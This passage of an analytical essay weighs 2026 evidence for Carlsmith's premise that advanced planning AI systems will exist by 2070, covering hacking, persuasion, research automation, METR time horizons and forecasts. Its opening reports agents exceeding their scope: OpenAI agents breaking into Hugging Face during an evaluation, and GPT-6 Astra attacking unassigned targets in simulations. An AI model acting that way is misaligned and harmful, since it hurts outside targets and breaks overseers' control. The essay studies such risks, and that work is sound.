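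Agents' behavior also provides evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on simulated attacks by an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

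OpenAI got the opposite ranking in its own test. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, describes an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, and neither test is a good guide to how often it would exceed its scope in other situations.

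The definition doesn't require a system to seek power for a lasting purpose of its own, and none of this evidence shows that one does. A planner that gains access to another computer because this will help it finish a task is already using a model of what access is good for. Carlsmith also wrote that strategic awareness comes in degrees and that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning. The best current agents probably have both planning ability and strategic awareness to a limited but real extent, so the main dispute is about advanced capability.

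### Hacking and persuasion

A system has advanced capability if it is superhuman at tasks that bring power and automates those tasks almost fully. A system could meet either condition without the other. For example, a program that does all of a company's bookkeeping, but slightly worse than a good accountant would, meets only the second.

In hacking, the strongest evidence for both conditions is OpenAI's own classification. On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. The 2025 version of the framework reserved the Critical level for systems that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. If GPT-6 Astra can do that, it comes close to fully automating a task on Carlsmith's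 list.

However, OpenAI's classification isn't an independent measurement, and the company has a reason to be cautious about a dangerous capability. In August it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. The test is therefore too easy for the model, and we can't tell from the score whether Astra would outperform the best human hackers against defenders who respond. The UK institute's attacks ran from start to finish, but they also took place in a simulation.

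The evidence on persuasion fits the definition more directly because it compares AI systems with very good humans. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A language model can persuade one person in one conversation without help, so both conditions may already be met for this task.

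Such conversations may not bring much power. A political movement needs people to decide what it wants, whom to approach and which allies to trust, and an AI system that is excellent at one-to-one persuasion may be poor at all of this. But copies of a model can talk to millions of people a day, while a human canvasser can talk to only a few dozen. Carlsmith set the threshold low on purpose, so a system that can persuade on that scale probably meets his definition, but only barely.

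Defences may also improve. If every large organisation uses AI to find and repair its own security flaws, hacking may give a system much less power than it would have in 2021. The definition refers to tasks that grant power in "today's world", but the report's deadline is 2070, so it is unclear whether this means the world of 2021 or the world in which the system appears.

### Mathematics and other research

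Scientific research is also on Carlsmith's list, and AI has made its most striking progress in mathematics. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz had earlier called it a "claimed" proof. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

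If the proof holds, it is strong evidence that AI can outperform the best humans at some mathematics, since mathematicians had sought one for more than 150 years. It is less clear evidence of near-full automation, because Alpoge was involved. The proof also brings little power by itself. Proving theorems suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, whereas a new drug or weapon has to be tested in experiments.

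Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains." That claim comes close to the first half of Carlsmith's capability test. But the post also collects many complaints from users that the model solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what they wanted it to do. Mowshowitz concludes that the model is most useful when people set up a problem so that solving it takes little judgement. A system that needs this help hasn't automated the job of the person who set up the problem, though it may outperform them at solving it.

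Epoch AI found a similar limit in ordinary office work. It tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capability, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores overstate how much work a model can take over. It is weaker evidence against the timeline premise, which only requires an AI system to be superhuman at something that brings power, not to be a competent employee at a research organisation.

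### How much AI research still depends on people

AI research is the best-documented test of near-full automation, because the companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

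| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

At these rates, AI is far from automating AI research as a whole. The successes also don't mean that agents work well unsupervised. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. The trend is also hard to interpret, because employees may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, in which case the figures understate the progress.

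OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of those ideas, according to iXBT. Some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions jointly with a coding agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

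Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out an entire research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers rejected both results. Two cases make a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's experience, in which agents do much of the technical work and people supply most of the judgement.

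The most detailed outside look at these questions is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it thought AI was likely responsible for most of the increase.

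Doubling the pace of research is a very large effect, but it isn't near-full automation. Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, though the pace could increase further. METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work autonomously.

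Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or AI helps most with work that doesn't limit progress. Both explanations suggest that self-reported productivity is a poor measure of automation.

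Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

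METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". Both thresholds concern the speed of AI research, so a company could cross them with very good AI assistants, well before it had a system that could do the research alone.

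### What METR's time horizons measure

Many forecasters use METR's "time horizons" to estimate when AI will automate research. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023 and GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026.

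By then, the models had begun to exceed what the tasks could measure. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained few very long tasks and the model could do some of the hardest. METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours, and warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

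On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites an account by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

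*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no human completed. When the reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate could still be biased if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

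Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't settle whether the timeline premise is true, because it compares a model with skilled people, while Carlsmith's definition compares it with the best. The original tasks are also well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. The November update included some that aren't, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account by MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

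AI models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can apparently meet that bar without producing something METR's staff would use.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Part of the gap was expected, since an expert who already knows a project may do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. Even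 a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on the company's own work is probably around two hours, about a twentieth of a 40-hour working week.

Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will automate research in the next year or two. They matter much less for a deadline in 2070. If task lengths doubled every four months, AI would make up even a hundredfold shortfall in a little over two years. Naam argues that real-world progress is much slower than this. Suppose, then, that the 16 minutes at OpenAI doubled only once every two years. It would still reach 2,000 hours, about a full working year, in the early 2050s:

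log₂(2,000 × 60 / 16) ≈ 12.9 doublings, or about 26 years.

This shows how slow progress would have to be for the strict reading of the premise to still be false in 2070. It isn't a forecast, because a trend can stop, and doing long tasks isn't the same as doing them better than the best humans.

### Whether such systems are affordable

The timeline premise also requires APS systems to be financially feasible, and cost doesn't look like the main obstacle. At customer prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest users used about $23,000 worth. OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and separately how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% and 30%.

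These are large sums for one person's tools, but a company or government could easily afford them for work that brought significant power. Brown's claim about GPT-6.2 Astra referred to a model that anyone could use for $20 a month. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, several of which METR examined at Anthropic. Outsiders who judge the premise by public models will therefore tend to underestimate what is feasible to build.

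### Forecasts published in 2026

Some people think AGI, usually a higher threshold than APS, has arrived or very nearly has. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might later date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans, a definition too vague to test.

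The company pointed to a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. But Astra got that score with supporting software that OpenAI designed, and it scored 62.7% with the standard software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the closed puzzles leave out most real-world complexity.

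Other forecasts put the automation of AI research within a few years. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If either happened, the AI system would have advanced capability even on a strict reading, provided it also did the research better than the best humans.

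The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, published a widely read scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that by about now AI would be completing software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real work by a factor of more than a hundred. Mowshowitz, however, thinks METR's estimate of a doubled research pace puts the world several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research long before it can finish long projects alone. Even a decade's delay in the scenario would hardly affect the timeline premise.

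Metaculus forecasters expect AGI somewhat later. In July 2026, their median date for a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a conversation test, a reading test and a mathematics exam and learn a video game, was August 2028. For a "general" system, the median was October 2032. That system must pass harder tests, including a longer conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, and must assemble a model car from instructions. About 1,900 people had forecast the second date. That median implies a 50% chance within six years, and presumably a much higher one by 2070. But the tests don't require a system to outperform the best humans at any task that brings power.

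The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more cautious and uses a much more demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

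Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. To estimate the chance by 2070, suppose that the other half of their probability falls evenly between 2050 and 2100. Two fifths of that half then comes before 2070, and the total is

0.80 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 56%.

The 56% is below Carlsmith's 65%, but it is for a much harder event, so it is closer to a minimum for the timeline premise than to an estimate of it. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

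Progress would have to stall for a long time for the premise to still be false in 2070. Methods that work well on checkable problems might never produce good judgement, or governments might stop the research before anyone learned how to build such systems. On the strict reading, I think these possibilities justify roughly a 5% to 10% chance that the premise is false. On the lenient reading, that chance is much lower.

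With Carlsmith's 2021 credences for the later premises, certainty about the timeline premise gives a final estimate of only 7.9%. For a reader already at 90% on that premise, becoming certain that APS systems exist would therefore raise the estimate by less than one percentage point.
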